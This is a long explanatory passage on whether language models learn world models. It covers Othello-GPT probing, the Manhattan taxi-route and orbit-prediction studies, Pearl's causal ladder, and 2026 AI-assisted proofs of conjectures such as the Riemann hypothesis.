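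Suppose that in every story in a training set, Anna puts a ball in the red box. Ben then moves it from one box to the other, an even number of times in half of the stories and an odd number in the rest. Each story ends with "The ball is in the" and a colour, and writers name the wrong box 10% of the time. A network that ignores Ben gives each colour a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693. The ideal predictor gives the correct box 0.9 and has an average loss of 0.325, which is the entropy. The difference, 0.368, is the divergence, which a network can remove only by making its prediction depend on whether Ben moved the ball an even or odd number of times. This amounts to working out where the ball is. A look-up table of every possible story would do equally well, so the argument also relies on the network being too small to store one.

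Sometimes the text leaves the ball's position uncertain. Suppose a story says only that Ben was alone with the boxes, and that he moves the ball in 30% of such stories. The ideal prediction is then a weighted average over the hidden states *c*, here the two boxes:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)$$

For "red", this gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Liu and colleagues start from this equation to prove the theorem about hidden concepts in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume enough data, a flexible enough network and training that fully succeeds.

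Even an ideal predictor needs to infer hidden states only as far as they affect the text. If a ball's weight never makes a difference to any story, training will not reward a network for representing it.

People's mistakes affect the text too. If Ben moves the ball while Anna is out of the room, Anna may later say that it is in the red box. To predict her words, a network has to track where she thinks the ball is. If the story also says where Ben later finds it, the network also has to track where the ball really is. But if every sentence came from people who shared Anna's mistake, an ideal predictor would reproduce the mistake and would not need to represent the truth. So the argument from prediction doesn't refute Sutton in cases where writers are wrong and nothing else in the text reveals the mistake.

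A more serious limit is that real networks are not ideal predictors. Suppose Ben never moves the ball in 49% of the stories, moves it once in another 49%, and twice in the remaining 2%. A network could use the shortcut "if Ben appears, the ball is in the blue box". Its average loss would be 0.360, close to the minimum of 0.325, but it would give the wrong box a probability of 0.9 in every story with two moves. A low average loss therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to track the ball.

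### "It only predicts tokens"

The argument that a network can't model the world because it "only predicts tokens" is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares training with evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to keep a vow of celibacy.

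Alexander's best example is a study by Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The task is purely token prediction, but the network represents the number of characters in the line as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line width by, in effect, rotating the curve. Nobody could have worked out this mechanism from the training objective.

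Alexander also argues that people are predictors in the same sense because, according to one influential theory, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. Even if that theory is right, text differs from sensory input because its information about the world comes through a writer.

A prediction task also doesn't prove that a network has a model of the world, because training can reward such a model without producing one. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that he had shown only that GPTs have a prediction task, not that they *are* predictors. Hinton's "forcing" argument has the same weakness. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether they contain a world model.

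### Othello

The best-known test uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. As with the ball, the current state depends on everything that has happened so far.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network with GPT's design on transcripts of Othello games, which are lists of squares such as "E3". They gave it no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are adjacent. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had just memorized games, they trained another network without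 any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That network's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified 26%. The comparison is necessary because a flexible probe could partly reconstruct the board from any record of the moves, and the researchers might then credit the network with the probe's reconstruction.

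Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. Suppose researchers find a number inside a network that is high whenever the ball is in the red box. The number could be a by-product with no effect on the output. To find out, they can set it to its "blue" value without changing the story. If the network now continues with "blue", it was using the number.

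Li and colleagues did this with Othello. They paused the network partway through its computation and adjusted its internal activity until the probe's reading of the board changed, for example until it classified one disc as the other colour. They had to repeat the change in each later layer because the network partly undid it. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The results on these impossible boards are more convincing, because the network can't have learned what usually follows a position that never occurs.

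Li and colleagues found that linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's internal activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time, and concluded that the network represented the board in a complicated way. But Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work well if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, rather than black from white. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong categories. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

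The network's method of working out the board is less impressive. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that describes the network's computations as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. One such heuristic might be that if someone has just played A4 and the opponent has a disc on B4, then B4 probably changes colour. Many of these rules together can get the board almost entirely right. The interventions still show that the network uses a representation of the board, however it arrives at one. But relying on local rules makes mistakes more likely in positions where the rules conflict or none of them applies.

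Vafa and colleagues also took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but the errors frequently left the set of legal next moves unchanged. The networks had apparently kept enough information about the board to choose the next move and lost some of the rest.

### Programs, places and an invented city

Othello has fixed rules, and its transcripts record every move. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard studied a case slightly closer to language by training a model on programs that steer a simulated robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program ran, but not in between. A probe could still predict from the model's activity which way the robot would be facing partway through a program the model was writing. Jin and Rinard also tested whether the probe was computing this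 itself rather than reading it from the model. They changed the meanings of the commands, for example by swapping "turn left" and "turn right", and trained a new probe to find the robot's state under the changed meanings. The new probe was less accurate, which suggests that the model itself represented the commands' original meanings.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models, which had learned from ordinary text, the names of places, historical figures and works of art. They trained linear probes to estimate the places' latitude and longitude and the dates of the people and works. The probes were fairly accurate on names they had not been trained on. This is evidence that something like a map and a timeline exists in models not trained specifically for geography or history. It is weaker evidence that the models use the map, because it comes mostly from probes.

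In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can put together a map from sentences about pairs of places, the question raised by the example of Dresden, Paris and Warsaw. They invented a city of 1,024 places scattered over a grid 100 kilometres across, and trained a small Qwen2.5 model on sentences that gave the distance and compass direction from one place to another but never a place's coordinates. For pairs it had never seen together, the model then estimated distances with an average error of 0.11%. A probe located places on the grid with an average error of 1.18 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres for the same model before this training.

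A person with such a map could use it to plan a journey. Xia and colleagues then trained the model on descriptions of the shortest routes between places. They left out all routes between 200 of the places, but included routes from those places to others. The model then found the exact shortest route between two of the 200 places 83.63% of the time. When the route training left out the 200 places entirely, the model never found the exact route, but on average its routes started about 5 kilometres from the right place and ended about 10 kilometres away. For a model without the earlier training on distances, both averages were about 49 kilometres. So the map partly carried over to a new task. But the model's navigation was fragile when the researchers pushed it off its route, and ordinary text describes places much less precisely and completely than the training sentences did.

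### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why researchers can easily overrate a network's world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no record of the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

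Their main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They wrote each route between intersections as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after slightly varying the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

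All three networks seemed to have learned the map. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were possible, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could usually identify the current intersection.

Vafa and colleagues then added two tests of coherence, on which a perfect map would score 1. In the first, which they called compression, the same continuations should be possible after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second, distinction, applies to two routes that lead to different intersections, where some continuation should be possible after one but not the other.

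| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

They also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes, and had to add impossible streets and flyovers to fit the routes. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstruction looked much more like Manhattan. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the network gives him one map when he turns right and a completely different one when he turns left.

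When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of the first network's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, the share of its routes that were possible fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The network trained on random wandering still produced possible routes more than 90% of the time when they replaced half of its turns. The first network was trained on shortest routes, which rarely include what follows a wrong turn, so its training data contained very little about large parts of the map.

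The same pattern appeared in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction and coped when the researchers forced unexpected moves. A network trained on championship games did poorly on both measures and failed as soon as they forced such moves. Li and colleagues had intervened on the network trained on random games. Whether Othello-GPT has a world model therefore depends on which games it learned from.

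The taxi results are compatible with the evidence from probes. The networks represented where the car was but not how the streets connect, and a driver needs both. The networks were also small and trained only on directions. The only test on general-purpose language models used logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. It scored 0.21 on compression, however, because when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often judged a further statement differently depending on which set it had been given. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but it clearly gave correct answers without a consistent model of the problem.

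### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study asks whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. His law also applies to problems other than orbits.

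The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network on the planets' positions, about 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A network that already contained Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn this, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different, nonsensical one each time. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass, and not on distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

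An inductive bias probe examines what a network learns easily rather than what its internal activity contains. Its developers argue that an ordinary probe may find several descriptions of the world in a network without showing which one the network relies on.

Part of the failure probably comes from the data. A light planet's path around its sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so very little about that mass can be inferred from positions alone, and even an ideal predictor wouldn't need to represent it. The comparison system had an advantage here. But the missing masses don't explain why the forces didn't decrease correctly with distance.

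Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found another cause. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Every token started with a random vector, so the network began with no information that position 3,500 is next to position 3,501. After training, a linear probe explained only 86% of the variation in the tokens' true positions, and a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds in the network's internal space. Without accurate distances, a network can't work out a force that depends on them.

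They made three changes to the set-up and tested them on simpler simulated orbits. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the positions in its training input so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. Finally, they limited the network to the last few positions instead of the whole history. It could then no longer fit a curve to a long stretch of the orbit, and its internal states came to represent Newton's forces.

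The same kind of network, also trained to predict positions, became more like Kepler's model when it could use a long history and more like Newton's when it could use only recent positions. So the 2025 result doesn't rule out learning a law of nature through prediction. But Liu and colleagues already knew which law they were looking for, and Newton's mechanics needs only the most recent positions, so their last change, which shortened the history, was a substantial hint. A critic can also fairly say that the network with the long history could predict the orbits from ellipses without using forces, and that training rewarded only prediction.

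### Three kinds of understanding

A large language model probably contains good world models of some things, poor ones of others, and many shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, therefore suggest asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds by what the model connects.

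*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature, or pattern of activity, that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures, and only the bridge itself produces its strongest activation. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. An increase that large is a crude test. A feature for the bridge's *name* might have much the same effect on the output, but it wouldn't respond to photographs.

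*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeping track of changes. The Othello network's representation of the board is a small example of tracking changes. The taxi networks kept track of the car but got the connections between streets badly wrong.

*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that produces them. The evidence for it comes from grokking, in which a network may spend a long time memorizing its training examples and then suddenly start to get new ones right. The network usually becomes simpler inside at the same time, as if the LOOK-UP program for falling objects had turned into EQUATION. The orbit network had not made this change for gravity, since it used a different law for each sample.

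Beckmann and Queloz think this evidence makes it increasingly hard to hold that language models merely imitate patterns in text. They also stress that a model doesn't discard its shortcuts when it develops better mechanisms, and may use several mechanisms in parallel, so a correct answer can come from any of them. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience, or who agrees with Searle that no program is enough for understanding, can accept these findings and still deny that the model understands.

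### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that having a world model isn't enough for understanding, though they don't claim that AI systems can't understand. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change.

They take their first case from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone sets up 641 dominoes and pushes the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a certain stretch of dominoes falls. An observer with a perfect world model of the dominoes could predict every fall. But if asked why that stretch never fell, the observer could say only that no neighbouring domino fell either. The better answer is that 641 is prime, and no individual domino's state contains that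 fact.

Similarly, a reader can check that each step of a proof follows from the one before and still not see why the steps come in that order or which of them contains the main idea. Many mathematicians can verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime of the form 4*n* + 1 is a sum of two squares, but struggle to understand it. Karl Popper argued that picturing electrons jumping between fixed orbits isn't enough to understand Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. He thought a person must also know that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies.

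An obvious reply is to include "641 is prime" in the world model. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a world model can contain any abstract fact that matters, the idea explains little and no experiment could count against it. This is a reasonable complaint about loose uses of the term. But there is evidence that some networks find compact rules behind many separate facts. Finding such rules is closer to what the domino observer lacks than tracking more dominoes would be. Researchers can directly test whether a network can identify which step of a proof matters.

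Gupta and Pruthi's argument doesn't support the map-and-territory objection, although both imply that certain models don't amount to understanding. Premise (4) is that understanding requires a model of the world, and Gupta and Pruthi deny only that such a model is sufficient. Their examples even count in favour of text, because a page of writing could explain what someone might not learn by watching. Someone who watched the dominoes all day might never think of prime numbers, and someone who watched a glowing tube of hydrogen would not find out what had puzzled Bohr.

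## Whether a model trained on human knowledge can find out new things

A system could learn an accurate and useful model of the world from people's writing even if it could never have worked that model out itself. Farrell and colleagues think large models are roughly in this position, since they only pass on what people have found out.

### Map users and mapmakers

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, separates using knowledge from acquiring it by imagining two programs that hold the same map. The map covers six places and records which of the fifteen pairs have a passage between them. Both programs run the same search procedure on the map to work out whether a traveller can get from one place to another and which route is shortest. They may find a route that the mapmaker never noticed.

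Each program then receives reports about a different network of passages, again covering all fifteen pairs. The first program records them as a new map and can immediately plan routes on it. The second keeps its old map. The two programs would have given identical answers to every possible question about the old network, so an examiner who asked all of those questions still could not have known which program could make a map.

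Wu accepts that the map inside each program is about the six places and produces the answers, so the argument doesn't depend on the worry that a probe might find information a network never uses. Wu concludes only that being able to use a map doesn't guarantee being able to make one, which is no evidence that any actual language model resembles the second program.

The same gap can appear with rules. Wu describes sixteen kinds of device, which differ in whether they have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. One of six possible rules decides which devices belong to a category. Two systems both start with the rule "trigger and charge" and classify all sixteen kinds correctly. They then receive labelled examples from a new category. A device with a gate, a shield and a charge but no trigger belongs to it, which leaves two of the six rules. A device with only a trigger and a gate does not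 belong, which leaves one, "(trigger or gate) and charge". The first system eliminates rules in this way and can then classify devices whose labels it never received, while the second keeps applying its old rule.

Suppose the second system can also read. If someone states the new rule in words, the system adopts it and applies it perfectly, so it has learned something new. It still can't work out a rule from examples, even when the examples contain all the information it needs.

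Choosing what to observe takes an ability beyond inferring rules from examples. Two systems might infer rules equally well and each be allowed to ask for sixteen labels. One asks about every kind of device once and finds the rule, while the other asks sixteen times about the device with none of the four features and learns nothing, because all six rules exclude that device. A system might also learn a rule and then lose it when someone clears its working memory.

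Wu sets out what each kind of evidence supports in a table, which runs roughly as follows:

| What researchers have shown | What this establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states track something across different presentations and affect the output | The system recognizes that thing in presentations of those kinds | Whether it can learn new distinctions from fresh evidence |
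| The system applies a rule or map by a procedure that researchers understand | It can handle untested cases within the procedure's range | Whether it could have discovered the rule or map |
| It repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | It can learn and use what someone describes to it | Whether it can learn the same things from examples |
| It repeatedly learns from sufficient observations | It can learn from observations in that range of cases | Whether it can choose informative observations and investigate by itself |
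| It keeps and reuses what it learned after stated interruptions | It retains knowledge under those conditions | Whether it can accumulate knowledge for longer or more broadly |

Models do get credit for some abilities in the table. One small network learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. Researchers trained it on 30% of the possible sums and worked out the procedure it used for the rest. Wu therefore credits the network with addition on this clock, including sums nobody has tried. But its success doesn't show that the trained network could infer a different operation from a few examples. Similarly, the interventions on Othello-GPT show that it uses a representation of the board, but they don't show whether it could learn another game by watching people play.

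Language models learn within a conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a model that reads the rules of a new game and may then form internal states about it, which would be learning from a description. A model can also learn from examples without changing its weights. Wu cites a 2023 study by von Oswald and colleagues, who built and examined networks that carry out the equivalent of a learning algorithm while they process their input. So we can't tell what a model can learn just from knowing that its weights stay fixed after training.

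People, too, learn most of what they know from others, and hardly anyone who understands gravity discovered it. Wu accepts this and doesn't think having a concept requires discovering it independently. The example of the two maps therefore doesn't show that either the woman in the Portuguese village or a language model fails to understand Warsaw. But it does affect what anyone can infer from a model's good answers. A defender of language models might say that a general ability to learn best explains their success on so many tasks. Wu thinks this inference can be good, but only if it draws on something besides the use of existing knowledge, because the two map programs perform identically at that.

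Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik drew a similar distinction in 2024, between *transmission* of existing knowledge and *innovation*. In one of their experiments, children, adults and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is associated with a compass but is useless for this task, whereas a teapot with a round base will work. The models came close to people at saying which objects belong together, but did less well at choosing the object that would work. The experiment is weak evidence about what current models can find out, because the models tested are now several generations old and the choice was among a few named objects whose shapes and uses people have often described.

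### Watching and acting

Judea Pearl's work gives a more general reason to think that a system that only observes cannot acquire some kinds of knowledge. He arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs. The bottom rung is association, such as how long heavy smokers tend to live. The middle rung is intervention, such as what would happen to someone who was forced to smoke five packs a day. The top rung is explanation after the event, as when a man of 80 who smokes five packs a day and is still alert wonders how he would be if he had never smoked. Pearl told Peterman that answering a question on any rung requires assumptions from that rung or a higher one.

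Suppose an engineer finds an old log from a boiler, with two columns labeled only X and Y. Both columns are 1 in 45% of rows, both are 0 in another 45%, and each kind of disagreement makes up 5%. X might record whether a valve is open and Y whether the pressure is high, in which case X causes Y, because opening the valve usually raises the pressure. Or Y might record the pressure and X the reading on a gauge that is usually correct, in which case Y causes X. The log looks the same in both cases.

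The difference matters as soon as the engineer sets X to 1 by hand, an action that Pearl writes as do(X = 1):

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } X \text{ causes } Y \\ 0.5 & \text{if } Y \text{ causes } X \end{cases}$$

Opening a valve raises the pressure, but pushing a needle up does not change the pressure, which is still high half of the time. A longer log would not help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same entries.

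This also limits the argument that good prediction requires a model of whatever produced the text. A network that predicts Y from X does best by giving probability 0.9 to the value of Y that matches X, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Training on this log therefore can't reward the network for getting the direction of causation right.

### Reading about experiments

Unlike this log, most text uses words such as "valve" and "gauge" and reports what happened when people did things. Suppose a network reads ten reports in which an engineer set X to 1 by hand, and Y was then 1 in all but the last. If X causes Y, the probability of this sequence is 0.9<sup>9</sup> × 0.1, or about 0.039. If Y causes X, it is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001. The reports are therefore about 40 times as probable if X is the cause. The network has the same evidence as the engineer, even though it has done nothing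 to the boiler, and it needs that evidence to predict the next report well.

Pearl's theorem still holds, because reports of experiments already contain information from the middle rung. He used to describe machine learning as stuck on the bottom rung, but by 2023 he had partly changed his mind about language models because the text they are trained on already contains people's causal knowledge. He later gave Peterman much the same reason.

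Pearl remains sceptical that language models can discover new things. He told Peterman that the right test is to give a system raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, and see whether it can do a scientist's job. He thinks language models can't do this without access to articles on the internet. A baby in a crib can do something similar by playing with her toys until she learns which ones make a noise. Pearl thinks babies are born with a curiosity that comes from wanting control over their surroundings, and that machines would need that curiosity too.

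This would be a severe test for scientists, because they read articles before they run experiments. A fairer version would let the model read about methods but hide the answer, for instance by removing the headings, as in the boiler log. The model could pass by asking the engineer to set X by hand a few dozen times and drawing the right conclusion, which in Wu's terms means choosing informative observations and learning from them. The orbit network that failed to find Newton's law is only a partial precedent, because it had not been trained on text and could not run experiments.

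Questions about smoking and cancer are a poor test of causal reasoning, since a model that answers correctly may be repeating what a doctor wrote. Pearl once said that faking intelligence amounts to having it. A system that merely stored the right answers to causal questions would need an amount of memory that grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so a system that answers well must be using a better method. This resembles the argument that Block's machine would be impossibly large. But Pearl told Peterman that a language model can get around this argument by taking the answers from people. A convincing test therefore needs causal questions whose answers no one has written down.

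### Learning from more than text

Premise (1) of the map-and-territory objection, that a language model learns only from what people wrote, no longer fits most leading models. Their training data can include photographs, and a photograph of Warsaw records light from the city's buildings regardless of what the photographer believes about them, although she chooses where to point the camera. Many models can also use tools. For example, a model can write and run a program, which may produce output nobody has seen before, and revise its answer in response.

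Reinforcement learning on checked answers departs further from the premise, because the results change the network itself. The network attempts problems, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. A correct answer earns the reward even if no person would have given it.

Richard Sutton thinks this is still too little. In October 2025 Patel returned to their conversation in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* and restated Sutton's case before replying to it. In his account of Sutton's view, people design the problems that models practise on, so even this training takes place in "human furnished playgrounds". Models learn only during a separate training phase, and learn nothing from the much larger amount of computing used to run them afterwards. Training is also wasteful, since it takes the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. And because models learn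 what a person would say next, they depend on concepts that people already have. On this view, a model trained on text from 1900 could not have come up with relativity.

Patel replies that imitation and learning from results work well together. Developers have used reinforcement learning to produce models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they could not have done so starting from an untrained network. Suppose an untrained network chooses at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and needs to produce a particular five-token answer. Its chance of success is about 3 in 10<sup>24</sup> per attempt, so it would practically never receive a reward to learn from. A network that has already learned from human text might succeed once in a hundred attempts and improve from there.

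He also gives the example of two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. Both became better than any person, and AlphaZero was the stronger. Patel concludes that human data may be unnecessary but still a good way to start, much as fossil fuels powered the societies that went on to build solar panels. Sutton could reply that the stronger program used no human data, and that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most of the world lacks.

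Patel thinks it is a matter of wording whether the starting point is a "world model" or just a model of people. He cares whether it helps a system learn from the facts. That is too quick an answer to whether language models understand the world, but it is a reasonable way to approach whether they can find out new things, because a scientist's early education is also mostly imitation.

Patel concedes several of Sutton's points. Current models don't keep learning from experience as animals do, and they learn slowly from results. An attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and marking it right or wrong gives at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.01 bits per attempt. An animal learns from everything it notices along the way. Patel thinks developers may be able to add something similar, since models already learn within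 a single conversation, but he says he doesn't know how well this would work.

So premise (1) is false as stated. Sutton's remaining points are that people choose what models practise on and that models stop learning too soon. Both are facts about how developers train current systems, and they make discovery harder but not impossible.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures, so nobody has had to rely on hypothetical cases like relativity since then. The best known of these conjectures is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* has a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. The hypothesis implies that the actual number of primes up to *n* never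 differs from the resulting estimate by much more than the square root of *n*. Up to a million, for instance, the estimate is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference, 129, is well below the square root, 1,000.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the whole proof.

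Memorization can't explain this result, because there was no proof to memorize. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI. But it takes a different approach and, by Masullo's own account, is far from ready. The problem was also considered hard beforehand, as forecasters a week earlier expected a solution in about 2035.

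It is harder to say how new the ideas are. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Alpöge's account suggests a new connection. He says the proof descends from an older argument by Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. That argument counts how many times certain functions vanish at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Claude proposed imitating it with a very long chain of theta lifts, which are operations from another part of number theory. For a sum with *X* terms, the chain is √*X* lifts long. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish his fellow mathematicians. Williams thinks it is too early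 to say whether the ideas will be useful elsewhere.

People contributed a great deal. Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since his student days. He combined two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work towards a similar situation for the full problem. By his account, Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits to little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof. The work also built on a method OpenAI had announced on 6 October and on many published theorems. So this doesn't show that a language model could have proved the hypothesis by itself. Chen and colleagues might describe Claude, Alpöge and Lean as a distributed system. But Claude supplied some of the decisive steps, since Alpöge says he lacked the expertise to do so.

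An earlier result involved less human direction. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had been asked to prove the hypothesis and failed, but had found a new result about the same function while trying. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined how the result related to earlier work.

### Unique games and permanents

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Some of these puzzles have a solution that satisfies nearly all the rules, while in others no solution satisfies more than a tiny fraction. Khot conjectured that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that an efficient method for doing so would also give efficient methods for thousands of other problems that most researchers think have none.

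On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof, with a Lean version, of a conjecture that Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Moshkovitz, who is Aaronson's wife. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is built recursively and differs from the two codes that specialists normally use for such problems. Her opinion is good evidence that the proof is original, because few people know better what researchers had tried. She also found the paper horribly written and its citations often irrelevant, and she suspects that a more natural proof exists.

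People were making progress as well. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students rushed to publish a related result before the AI proof appeared. They proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, also with a new code. Minzer had worked on the subject for seven years, and the team wrote the 95-page paper in three days, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). The AI proof went further, but people had posed the question it answered and had spent two decades developing methods in the field.

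The Chinese report adds that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and a day later withdrew three and repaired fourteen because of a sign error. Aaronson noted in his post on the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate. The reliability of proofs with Lean certificates therefore comes partly from the checker. Human mathematicians make sign errors too, so the mistakes are poor evidence that the model didn't understand its own arguments.

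A third case makes it harder to attribute the successes to luck. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture compares the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For the grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computing the determinant of a large grid takes relatively few additions and multiplications. Valiant conjectured that the permanent takes far more, a number that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The two proofs give different lower bounds on that number, so neither simply reproduces the other's result.

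### Correct proofs that nobody can follow yet

For now, people know that these results are true without knowing why. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's proofs. Alpöge joked that a written version of his own proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real figure at 60,000. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them themselves.

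Gupta and Pruthi distinguish between checking the steps of a proof and grasping its main idea. Lean only checks the steps, and nobody thinks it understands number theory. Something in Claude directed its search for the proof. There are so many possible proofs that blind trial and error would never have reached this one, for the same reason that an untrained network would never stumble on a five-token answer. A sceptic might say that Claude is not very different from Lean and simply produced attempts until Lean accepted one, but that leaves out what directed the search. We can't tell from the proof whether it was a grasp of the main idea or a large collection of useful habits.

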